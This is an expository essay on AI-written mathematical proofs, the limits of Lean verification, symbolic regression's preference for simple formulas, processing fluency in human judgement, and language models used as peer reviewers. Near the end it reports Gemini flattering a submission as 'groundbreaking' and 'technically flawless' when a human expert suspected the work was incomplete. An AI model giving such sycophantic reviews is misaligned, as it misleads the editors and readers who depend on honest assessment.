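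For each pair of proofs, the researchers divided the number of citations they shared by the number that appeared in either. This ratio averaged about 0.68 between AI proofs and 0.37 between AI and human ones. About 40% of Opus's citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% of those in the human proofs. For Proposition 5.18, the human proof combines three earlier theorems, while the AI proof starts from the definition of proportion, and the two share no citations. Asking GPT-6 Astra to prefer established theorems made almost no difference.

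Some of this difference exists only because the models had to list everything they used, while Euclid's text often leaves definitions and axioms unstated. Opus followed the same path as the human proof at a different level of detail in about 68% of cases, and took another route in only 27%.

Opus made between 7 and 10 errors in each run, mostly in propositions with long human proofs. An AI judge found no errors in the proofs by Fable and GPT-6 Astra, which cited about 2.6 times as many results as the human proofs. The two models that cited most made the fewest mistakes in this test, though proofs that rebuild everything from the basics may be tedious to read. Euclid's theorems are very well known, so the result may not hold for new research.

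In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found a similar lack of economy in proofs that Lean had checked. He compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, which people wrote and revised over many years. One can shorten a proof by proving each repeated piece once and reusing it. OpenAI's proofs achieved 31% of the shortening available this way, compared with 73% for mathlib. Excluding proofs that call automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%.

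Unnecessary intermediate results also lengthened 40% of OpenAI's proofs, compared with 13% of mathlib's. Some of the gap may exist because mathlib's contributors rewrite proofs so that others can reuse them. Aryal also withdrew one of his first impressions after finding that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use more automation, and that without it they are no more compressible than mathlib's.

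### What Lean certifies

The proof checker Lean would catch a wrong sign that a reader might overlook in an elegant argument. About 45% of the 722 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. The day after the release, the company withdrew three papers because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

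None of the three had Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. This is weak evidence that papers with code are less likely to contain errors, because there was only one underlying error and 55% of the papers had no code, so chance alone would have put the error among them more often than not. The stronger reason to trust checked proofs is that Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

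But Lean can only check a proof of the statement that someone has typed in. Buzzard's blog gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, in which $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. This is false in Lean, where the natural numbers include 0, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts it as a statement but would reject any proof of it. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would be true because no such *n* exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

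The code may also leave out the main result, as it did for about 38 of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, although OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. Similarly, the Lean version of the 9/4 theorem leaves out division.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. Presumably a wrong definition would have made the theorem false, and so impossible to prove.

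Lean itself can have bugs. Its creator, Leonardo de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding them, and Lean's developers had to fix errors in the proof checker in August 2026. Users can now recheck a proof with four additional checkers. Claude wrote one of these under close human supervision and proved it consistent, assuming that standard set theory is. A false proof would have to pass every checker, but the checkers don't test whether the statement being proved is the intended one.

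*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) says that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify a paper in Lean. As this becomes routine, mathematicians will have less reason to rely on elegance as evidence that a proof is correct.

### Certainty and understanding

Lean also doesn't check whether a result matters or whether its proof teaches anyone anything. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) discuss Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Claude wrote in 11 days. They think the code probably has little lasting value, because nobody seriously doubted the theorem. By contrast, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down gave a new result, and Lean's check removed nearly all doubt about it. Yet the paper describes the written proof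 as mostly incomprehensible.

Buzzard puts rigour ahead of beauty. In Xena's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, he recalls that nine years earlier he stopped trusting many human mathematicians on technical details, which led him to Lean. When he heard of a new counterexample in May 2026, he first asked whether anyone had formalised it.

Rota and the mathematician William Thurston valued proofs for a different reason, which was that proofs help people understand mathematics. Rota thought that mathematicians call a piece of mathematics beautiful when it enlightens them. Thurston wrote in 1994 that mathematicians' job is to help people understand mathematics. His example was the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked more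 cases than anyone could read. Thurston thought that people who objected to the proof mostly believed the theorem but wanted to understand why it was true.

The philosopher Yehuda Rav took this further by imagining a machine that could answer any mathematical question. According to *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026), Rav thought a proof also provides methods and connections to other problems, which a bare answer does not. On this view, Srivastava could accept the proof of problem 4 and still want a better one.

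Rigour and understanding do not have to compete. Buzzard and his co-authors write that formalisation is valuable because people can use it to do more mathematics, and Buzzard is continuing his formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Checking a proof can even lead to understanding. The mathematician Peter Scholze had doubts about one of his proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), the team also simplified the proof, although they did not fully understand it while they worked on it.

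In *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao distinguishes generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. For problem 1196, AI tools made the first two very fast, but experts still needed time to connect the proof with earlier work and explain it clearly. In *Even more on AI and math*, a researcher who writes as aifails describes an AI proof of a problem he had failed to solve when he was younger. Repeated AI checks found no fault, and he believed the proof was correct. He still could not see the intuition behind it, so he proved the result again himself.

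## What do machines find when they are told to prefer simple equations?

Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, but no program can certify that an equation fitted to data is a law of nature, so researchers have to judge the equation by how well it fits and how simple it is. Symbolic regression automates that judgement, so its record is a direct test of whether selecting for simplicity leads to the truth.

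### How the search works

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as a tree. In the tree for $c\sqrt{L/g}$, the top node is a multiplication sign with two branches. One branch holds the constant *c*, and the other holds a square root, with a division sign below it and *L* and *g* below that. The tree has six nodes, and the number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's complexity.

Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, describes the most common method, which imitates natural selection:

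1. The program generates a population of random formulas.
2. It measures how far each formula's predictions are from the data, and discards the worst formulas.
3. It changes some of the survivors by *mutation*, which replaces part of a tree, for example a plus sign with a times sign.
4. It combines others by *crossover*, in which two trees swap branches.
5. It repeats the cycle until a formula is accurate enough or time runs out.

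To prevent overfitting, some programs add a penalty to the error in proportion to the formula's complexity. Others keep the most accurate formula at each level of complexity. These formulas form a curve called the Pareto front, and the user picks one. Desmond points out that the usual ways of picking have no rigorous justification but can radically alter the result.

The user also decides which operations the program may use. The function tan *x* has two nodes if tangents are allowed, but five if it has to be written with sines and cosines as sin *x*/cos *x*.

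### Where a simple law stops working

Suppose a researcher times pendulums of different lengths, in places where gravity differs, with errors of about 1%. None swings more than 10 degrees to either side. A good search will find the textbook formula for the period:

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{L/g}$$

The period of an ideal pendulum is in fact slightly longer, and depends on the angle θ of the swing, in radians:

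$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{L}{g}}\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta^4}{3072} + \dots\right)$$

When a pendulum swings to 10 degrees, the correction to the short formula for its period is only 0.19%, which measurement errors of 1% easily hide. A penalty on complexity removes the correction, and the short formula is right to within the accuracy of the data. But the correction grows to 1.7% at 30 degrees, 7.3% at 60 and 18% at 90. For a one-metre pendulum that swings to 90 degrees, the formula gives a period of 2.01 seconds, about 15% shorter than the true 2.37 seconds.

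The formula alone does not show where it stops working, because it does not include the angle. To find out, the researcher needs a record of which swings the data covered, or new measurements at larger angles.

### Paying for each symbol

How large should the penalty be? Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022), in *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, avoid choosing λ by measuring error and complexity in the same unit. They ask how much information it takes to write down the formula, its constants and the data's deviations from it. For a formula with *k* nodes and *n* different symbols, the total is

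$$\text{description length} = -\ln P(\text{data} \mid \text{formula}) + k \ln n + \text{cost of constants}$$

and the formula with the smallest total wins. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

By this measure, the first correction makes the pendulum formula roughly 15 nats more complex. If the swings are spread evenly up to 10 degrees, the better fit offsets only about 0.0016 nats per measurement, so it would take about 9,000 measurements to justify the correction. If the swings go up to 90 degrees, the better fit offsets more than 10 nats per measurement, and a handful of measurements are enough.

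Bartlett and colleagues also replaced the evolutionary search with an exhaustive one. Using eight basic symbols, their program generated all 5.2 million valid formulas of up to ten nodes, of which about 134,000 were mathematically distinct. They applied it to the expansion rate of the universe, *H*, at different times in the past. Cosmologists describe the rate with the Friedmann equation, $H^2 = a + bx^3$, where *x* is the factor by which the universe has expanded since then. The constant *a* represents dark energy, and $bx^3$ represents matter.

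On 32 measurements from ageing galaxies, the Friedmann equation came 39th. The table compares it with the winner, in nats.

| | $H^2 = ax^2$ (1st) | $H^2 = a + bx^3$ (39th) |
|---|---|---|
| Deviations from the data | 8.36 | 7.28 |
| Formula | 5.49 | 12.48 |
| Constants | 2.53 | 3.76 |
| Total | 16.39 | 23.51 |

The Friedmann equation fits the data better than the simpler formula and ranks lower only because it is longer. Desmond converts the difference in their scores into odds of 1,240 to 1 in favour of the simpler formula, but he does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong. Most of the measurements go back no further than *x* = 2, where the two formulas differ by less than 2%, but at *x* = 10 they differ by a factor of two. On a second set of data, from 1,590 supernovae, the top-ranked formula was $H^2 = ax^x$, which at *x* = 10 gives an expansion rate more than 5,000 times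 that of the Friedmann equation.

To test when the correct formula would come first, the team generated artificial data from the Friedmann equation. With errors of 20%, about the same as in the real data, the equation needed about a thousand measurements to rank first. With errors of 5%, ten were enough. The score therefore favors a more complex formula only when the data support the added complexity, and when data are scarce it may pick a formula simpler than the true one.

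### Six nodes and no physics

The description-length score still depends on which symbols the formulas can use. Bartlett and colleagues' symbols did not include the number 3, so their program had to write $x^3$ as *x* times *x* times *x*. Allowing the shorter form would have moved the Friedmann equation up only from 39th to 38th, and from 37th to 34th on the supernova data.

The choice mattered far more when Desmond and his colleagues studied inflation, a burst of very rapid expansion that most cosmologists think took place just after the Big Bang. They searched for the formula that gives the energy of the field behind it, φ, and had only three measured numbers to test it with. The winner was

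$$\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\varphi))))$$

This formula counts as simple because it has only six nodes and repeats the same operation. Few physicists would call it elegant, and Desmond thinks it unlikely to follow from any sensible theory of particles.

The team then replaced the penalty on the formula, *k* ln *n*, with one learned from a catalogue of published theories of inflation, so that familiar combinations of symbols scored better. For the same three measurements, the best-scoring formula changed to $a(b + (\ln \varphi)^2)$ under one set of allowed operations, and to $a\varphi^{b/\varphi}$ under another. A learned penalty can also distinguish between formulas that contain the same symbols, such as sin *x* + sin *y* and sin(sin(*x* + *y*)), because vibrating systems often produce sums of sines but hardly ever a sine of a sine.

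A penalty for complexity might reflect something general about nature. Constantin, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Patterns in the Equations of Physics*, counted the symbols in 1,101 formulas from four collections, including Richard Feynman's lectures and a large handbook. A few operations dominate, and frequency falls by a roughly constant factor at each step down the ranking. In random formulas of similar size, operations that take the same number of inputs are about equally common. Constantin and colleagues suggest using the pattern in physics formulas to rule out implausible candidate equations.

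This is an empirical version of the trained taste that McAllister described, and it has the same weakness. People chose which formulas to publish and teach, so the pattern may partly reflect what is easy to communicate, as Constantin and colleagues acknowledge. One collection consists of 71 proposed formulas for inflation, at most one of which can be right. The study also left out equations with derivatives or integrals, such as Dirac's equation for the electron. A search guided by these habits would rank a new kind of law low.

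### Textbook laws

The best-known early success, *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019), relied on the strong assumption that many physics formulas have consistent units, symmetries, and parts that share no variables. The program trained a neural network to fill the gaps between data points, then used it to test for these properties. Given data on the force between two masses and the nine variables in its formula, the program used units to reduce the nine variables to six. It then found that only the differences between certain coordinates mattered, which removed two more, and that the formula split into two factors. It solved each factor separately and recovered Newton's law of gravitation.

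AI Feynman found all 100 formulas that its designers took from Feynman's lectures, while the best earlier software found 71. On a harder set, it found 90%, compared with 15%. Udrescu, Tan and colleagues made the program much more resistant to noise in *AI Feynman 2.0* (2020) and had it look for the best formula at each level of complexity. *Rediscovering the Lunar Equation of the Centre with AI Feynman* (2025) notes that the results still depend on experts' preprocessing, especially their choice of coordinates.

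A preference for simple formulas also doesn't help if the search never reaches the right one. Bartlett and colleagues gave several programs 100,000 noise-free points from the bell curve, one of the textbook formulas. Their exhaustive search found it among expressions with seven nodes. The popular evolutionary program PySR ran for ten hours on 24 processor cores and found only approximations.

### Laws that nobody could remember

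Language models can now propose formulas too, but their training data includes textbooks, so a model that produces a famous equation may only have memorized it. To prevent this, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built 239 problems for *LLM-SRBench*. For 111 of them, they rearranged a known equation to solve for a different variable. For the other 128, they added invented but plausible terms to familiar equations, such as an unusual saturation term in the rate of a chemical reaction.

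The table shows how one of the best methods did with the model GPT-4o-mini. A formula counts as accurate if all its test predictions are within 10% of the true values.

| Problems | Accurate formula | Correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations | 40% | 32% |
| Invented terms, chemistry | 53% | 11% |
| Invented terms, biology | 29% | 17% |
| Invented terms, physics | 36% | 10% |
| Invented terms, materials science | 88% | 20% |

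In materials science, the method usually found a formula that predicted well, but only one in five had the right form. Methods that found more correct formulas also predicted better outside the range of the original data. *ERBench* (2026) argues that developers should judge these programs outside that range, where the pendulum formula would fail.

The models in that test are old, but newer systems still have difficulty with the invented terms. In *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026), the best system found the correct formula for 12.7% of these problems, while PySR, which uses no language model, found it for 5.2%. Rearranged equations seem easier. *AutoSR* (2026) reports a system that solved all six it tried, in 6 to 16 minutes each. However, its developers chose the six, and a model may still recognise a textbook equation after it has been rearranged.

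Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, tested fourteen models on 118 problems from current research. In one part, they added new terms to a published formula, hid the altered formula in a simulator and let the models run experiments. GPT-6 did best by far, recovering the complete formula in 42% of cases.

Remembering a published formula helped the models recover that part of the hidden law, but not the complete law. They recovered the published part 92% of the time when all fourteen models could recite the formula in advance, compared with 61% when none could. They recovered the complete law in 12% to 13% of cases either way. For a variant of the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a substance absorbs light, every model found the published part but none found the rest.

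In the other part, the models proposed formulas for real data, and a judge checked them against scientific requirements drawn from the literature. When one model's formula fitted the data for a problem better than another's, it was also more scientifically valid only 53.6% of the time (counting ties in validity as half), barely better than chance. One model's best-fitting formula in nuclear physics contained a peak that does not exist.

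Models were also poor at selecting among their own formulas. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini choose from groups of five. In 60% of cases, it passed over a formula that was better than its choice in fit or validity and no worse in the other.

### Accurate orbits and the wrong force

A model can also predict extremely well without using any law a physicist would recognise. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions explain all the variation.

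The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet, and used PySR to find a formula that fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance.

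PySR recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities directly, so PySR did not cause the error. The wrong formulas were short, but they described the transformer's predictions rather than nature. A short formula extracted from a neural network can therefore be wrong even if the network makes excellent predictions on the task it was built for.

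### The razor inside neural networks

The failure is more surprising given neural networks' built-in bias towards simple functions. A network that takes seven yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer has 128 possible input combinations, so there are $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, functions it might compute. Almost all of them have outputs that look random. But a network whose parameters are set at random, before any training, tends to compute a simple function, as *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?* (2024) explains. Many more parameter settings produce a given simple function than a given function without a pattern.

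*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues that neural networks' bias toward simple functions is strong enough to offset the far greater number of complex ones. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) says that this bias helps on structured data but probably does harm if the data are closer to random.

What is simple for a network also depends on how people present the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring positions as no more alike than distant ones. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of Kepler's ellipse almost perfectly. With two, it encoded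 the gravitational force, with an $R^2$ of about 0.999.

Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from just its last two, if the time between them is short. Liu and colleagues knew this and built it into the network, and they also knew to look for the force. The version that encoded ellipses made more accurate long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. Someone who did not know Newton's laws and kept the network that predicted best would have discarded the one that had found the force.

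## Why does polished work persuade human and machine reviewers?

Without a proof checker or a decisive experiment, reviewers have to judge a result by reading about it. Their judgement depends partly on how easy the reading feels, which psychologists call *processing fluency*. Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, argues that fluency explains why people often link beauty with truth. People find things prettier when they are easy to perceive and more believable when they are easy to process, so the same feeling of ease influences both judgements.

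According to Schwarz, people ask whether a claim fits what they already know, is consistent, is supported by evidence, is believed by others, and comes from a credible source. They can answer these questions by considering the details or by relying on how easy the claim is to process. The shortcut makes some sense, because contradictions and unfamiliar ideas do slow a reader down. But so do tiredness and a bad font, and people notice the difficulty much more readily than its cause. In an experiment by Schwarz and a colleague, people expected an exercise routine to be more demanding when the instructions were printed in a hard-to-read font.

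Symmetry, balance and simplicity all make an object easier to process, which may be why people like them. Symmetry can also mislead people about whether something is correct. In two experiments, people who had to judge quickly whether sums shown as patterns of dots were right accepted more of them when the patterns were symmetrical. This happened with wrong sums as well as right ones, so symmetry had not simply made the calculation easier.

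### Legible and familiar claims

In the classic experiment on fluency and truth, *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Some were in easily legible colours such as red and blue, and others in fainter ones such as yellow and light blue. The students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the legible ones more often.

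The effect was small, at *d* = 0.13, where *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. At *d* = 0.5, a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time.

The effect of colour contrast on belief may not be real. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. Combined with earlier studies, these results suggest that the effect is less robust than psychologists had thought.

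Repetition has a stronger and more reliable effect than colour. Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies estimated the effect at *d* = 0.49. Repetition can also change where people think a claim came from. In an experiment that Schwarz describes, people read statements, such as one claiming that the wax in noodle cups causes cancer in rats, either two or five times. They were more likely to attribute a statement to *Consumer Reports* rather than to a tabloid if they had read it five times.

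Good typesetting alone probably does little to persuade reviewers of a false result, but the result may be more persuasive if it restates a familiar idea in familiar terms.

### The feeling of insight

Readers of an elegant argument often feel that everything suddenly falls into place. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether this feeling can make a claim seem more true even when it doesn't come from evidence for the claim. They gave 300 people statements with one scrambled word, such as "iliuthm is the lightest of metals". People who unscrambled the word rated the statement as more likely to be true, even if it was false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha" moment (*d* = 0.63).

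*Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022) extended this to claims that nobody can check, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion", with the last word scrambled. The study recruited 1,500 people, then another 1,500 to repeat the experiment. On a truth scale from 1 to 12, the first group rated claims 7.21 on average when they had an aha moment and 6.35 when they did not. The second group's averages were 7.34 and 6.52. These effects are smaller, with *d* around 0.24.

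That comparison doesn't show whether the belief or the aha moment came first. Someone who already believes that free will is an illusion may find the missing word more easily, and enjoy finding it more. In a further experiment, some participants unscrambled the word within the claim, while others unscrambled it alone and saw the claim ten seconds later. The average rating was 6.94 in the first group and 5.98 in the second, which was about the same as when people rated the claims before solving anything. Participants were assigned to the groups at random, so earlier beliefs are unlikely to explain the difference. However, the researchers later excluded many participants, including those who never had an aha moment.

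Outside such experiments, solutions to puzzles are more likely to be correct when they come with a feeling of insight, according to evidence reviewed in *The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026). Experimenters can also induce false insights by first showing people words that suggest a wrong answer, but *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* reports that these feel weaker than true ones.

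McGuinness and colleagues also reanalysed diaries in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each day for two weeks. The participants rated each idea from 1 to 7, and again six months later.

| Ideas | Rating on the day | Rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha | 3.98 | 4.45 |
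| Physicists, without | 3.16 | 3.80 |

The lead of the writers' aha ideas fell from 1.12 points to 0.26, while that of the physicists' fell only from 0.82 to 0.65. McGuinness and colleagues suggest that insight is a better guide in physics because problems in physics usually have a definite answer. The physicists' result is some evidence for experts' intuition, but they were rating the creativity of their own ideas, and six months is often too short to find out whether an idea in theoretical physics is true.

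### Satisfying explanations

Simple explanations also appeal to people more than the probabilities justify. In experiments that the psychologist Tania Lombrozo published in 2007, people read about an alien patient with two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two diseases could explain one each.

If one alien in 1,000 has the single disease, and one in ten has each of the other two, independently, then one in 100 has both of the common diseases. That explanation is therefore ten times as likely as the rare disease. Lombrozo found that people gave up the simpler explanation only when they had disproportionately strong evidence of this kind. Some who chose a simple but unlikely explanation later overestimated how common its disease was. People behaved as if simpler explanations had higher prior odds, as in the Bayesian argument for Occam's razor, but they didn't check whether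 the subject justified that assumption.

But people do not always prefer simpler explanations. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, they also tend to like explanations that are longer, include more causes, or give the phenomenon an empty label.

Irrelevant neuroscience can have a similar appeal, as Deena Weisberg and colleagues found in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes their study and two new ones. Weisberg's participants rated explanations of psychological findings, such as the finding that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. Good explanations gave a reason, such as that people have trouble taking another point of view. Bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions added that brain scans point to circuits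 in the frontal lobe, which didn't help explain the finding.

In Weisberg's study, the 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated bad explanations higher when those explanations included irrelevant information about the brain. The 48 experts did not, and they found good explanations less satisfying when the information was added.

Later results vary. Over many years, Väth and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students rate explanations from −2 to 2. Adding a sentence about the brain barely changed the average rating of a bad explanation, from −0.04 to 0.07, and lowered the rating of a good one from 0.83 to 0.28. In their online study of 430 people, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. A meta-analysis of 60 experiments found a mild but reliable effect.

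Brain images seem to make an article almost no more credible. An early study had found that they did increase credibility, but Michael, Newman and colleagues repeated it ten times with nearly 2,000 people and, after including the original data, estimated an effect close to zero (*On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, 2013).

These studies are moderately reassuring about expert review, since expertise protected people from being swayed by the sentence about the brain. But many papers combine several fields, and their reviewers may be novices in some of them.

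### When clarity ends an inquiry

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that a feeling of understanding leads people both to believe a claim and to stop investigating it. Nobody has time to investigate everything fully, so people use the feeling to judge when they have thought enough. They continue while they are confused and stop when the matter seems clear. But people can feel that they understand something when they do not, so anything that produces the feeling can end an inquiry before anyone finds the flaws.

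Nguyen also explains how clarity can be imitated. People who understand a subject can connect its facts, classify new cases, explain them and tell others about them. A false theory can make all of this feel easy, as conspiracy theories do when they trace every event to one hidden plot. The inventor of such a theory has two advantages over an honest researcher. They can make the theory as clear as possible because it doesn't have to be accurate, and it only has to hold up until the reader stops examining it.

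Work can create false clarity without anyone intending to deceive. One of Nguyen's examples is ranking countries by quality of life with a single number. Officials may create such a number for good reasons, but it still gives people a stronger sense of understanding than it should. A research system that keeps whatever its reviewers find clear could accumulate false clarity in the same way.

Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. His account fits the study of Cantor's proof, in which how beautiful students found the proof was more closely related to their feeling of understanding than to their test scores.

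The philosopher J. D. Trout goes further and argues that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by their predictions. Nguyen replies that this may suit science as a long collective project, but not people who must decide quickly. Both points apply to reviewers, who contribute to that project but have only a few hours for each paper.

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised a related concern about AI in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They describe four roles that scientists imagine for it. An oracle would digest the literature and suggest hypotheses. A surrogate would generate data, for example by standing in for human participants. A quant would analyse data too complex for people, and an arbiter would judge papers and proposals.

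Messeri and Crockett think that in all four roles AI could lead scientists to believe that they understand more than they do. They warn of three illusions:

- Scientists may think they understand a phenomenon deeply because a model predicts it well. The network that predicted planetary orbits while implying the wrong force could easily give this impression.
- They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools.
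- They may think that an AI tool has no point of view, although it reflects its training data and the choices of its developers.

They fear that scientists would then produce more but understand less. Their article is an argument rather than an experiment, so it does not show how common these illusions are.

### When ease is a fair guide

Fluency may still be a good guide to truth when people encounter more true statements than false ones. Nguyen cites an analysis by Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, who reach this conclusion and also find that fluency becomes a better guide as the share of true statements rises.

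Suppose a reader reads 1,000 claims equally often, and 800 of them are true. If a claim later feels familiar because she has read it before, it has an 80% chance of being true. If only 300 were true, the chance would be 30%.

People seem to learn from experience to associate ease of processing with truth, and they can unlearn it. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports an experiment with a training phase in which statements that were easy to process tended to be false. Afterwards, participants judged easily processed statements less likely to be true. In another experiment, people who had learned to distrust statements in legible colours also distrusted repeated statements.

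This reply to Nguyen depends on people finding out when they are wrong. He notes that engineers soon discover a bad theory of bridge building because their bridges fall down, but many claims about values, society or esoteric science have no such test. Mathematicians who use Lean can learn within hours that a smooth argument was wrong, but a reviewer who recommends an unsound paper may never learn of the mistake, especially if nobody repeats the experiment.

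Academics learned what a sound paper feels like from journals, where most proofs are correct. That experience prepares them poorly for unchecked AI output, such as the confident but mostly wrong proofs that models gave the First Proof team.

### Complex prose and weaker papers

Language models have already changed what reviewers can infer about a paper from good writing. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To identify machine-assisted papers, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the words in the two versions, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

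After researchers posted their first paper with signs of machine assistance, their output rose by an average of 36% to 60%, depending on the repository, relative to similar researchers who had posted none. The increase was smallest, at 23.7%, for researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries who posted in fields such as physics and mathematics. It was largest, at 89.3%, for biologists with Asian names at Asian institutions. This suggests that much of the gain came from machine assistance making it easier to write in English.

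Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity by sentence and word length. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication for papers without signs of machine assistance, but a lower chance for machine-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared for promotional language.

Long sentences and words make a text harder to read, so fluency does not explain the original pattern. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that precise technical prose used to be a rough sign of the care behind the research, because it took years of practice. A language model can now produce it in seconds for any paper, good or bad.

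The strength of this evidence depends on how the team measured quality. It judged preprints by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published them by June 2024. The preprints in this comparison dated from 2023 or later, so the oldest had about 18 months to get through review and the newest had almost none. The pattern held when the team controlled for field and month. It also held for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, where the team used reviewers' scores to measure quality.

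But publication and reviewers' scores measure appeal more directly than soundness. Complex prose did not persuade reviewers of machine-assisted papers, who may have given low marks because the research was weak or because they recognised the style and disliked it. Kusumegi and colleagues write that such language often disguises weak work, but their data show only that it stopped predicting success. To learn whether it deceives reviewers, someone would have to check whether the accepted papers are correct.

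The study has other limits. Its detector examined only abstracts and probably missed authors who heavily edited a language model's text. Researchers who were about to write more papers may have been more likely to start using a language model. The models were early ones, and later models write much better.

Losing this signal is not entirely bad, since the signal favoured native English speakers whatever the quality of their research. But Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely instead on authors' reputations and institutions, which could be just as unfair.

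### What machine reviewers notice

Conferences are turning to language models to help review a growing number of submissions. Polish might raise the scores these models give, even if the models don't feel fluency, because they learn from text that people wrote and developers often adjust them to agree with human reviewers. If human reviewers favour polished papers, a model that imitates them well will probably do the same.

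Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, gave language models an unusually large role in reviewing, and every accepted paper listed an AI model as its first author. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain that they had refined the AI reviewers' instructions to bring their scores closer to those of human reviewers on older papers. Three models then scored each of 253 complete submissions from 1 to 6. Human experts, who did not see the models' reviews, assessed the 79 papers that averaged at least 4, and the organisers accepted 48.

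| Reviewer | Average score | Average difference from the human score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Gemini gave papers an average score above the threshold for the next stage. Raising the threshold could correct for a generous reviewer, but the models also disagreed about which papers were better. The correlation between pairs of models' scores averaged only 0.48. People reviewed only the papers that the machines had rated highly, so the comparison does not show how many good papers the machines rejected.

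In one review, Gemini called a paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless". The human expert who read the same paper suspected that its authors had left the experiments unfinished or reported only the favourable results. Bianchi and colleagues describe such praise as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter.

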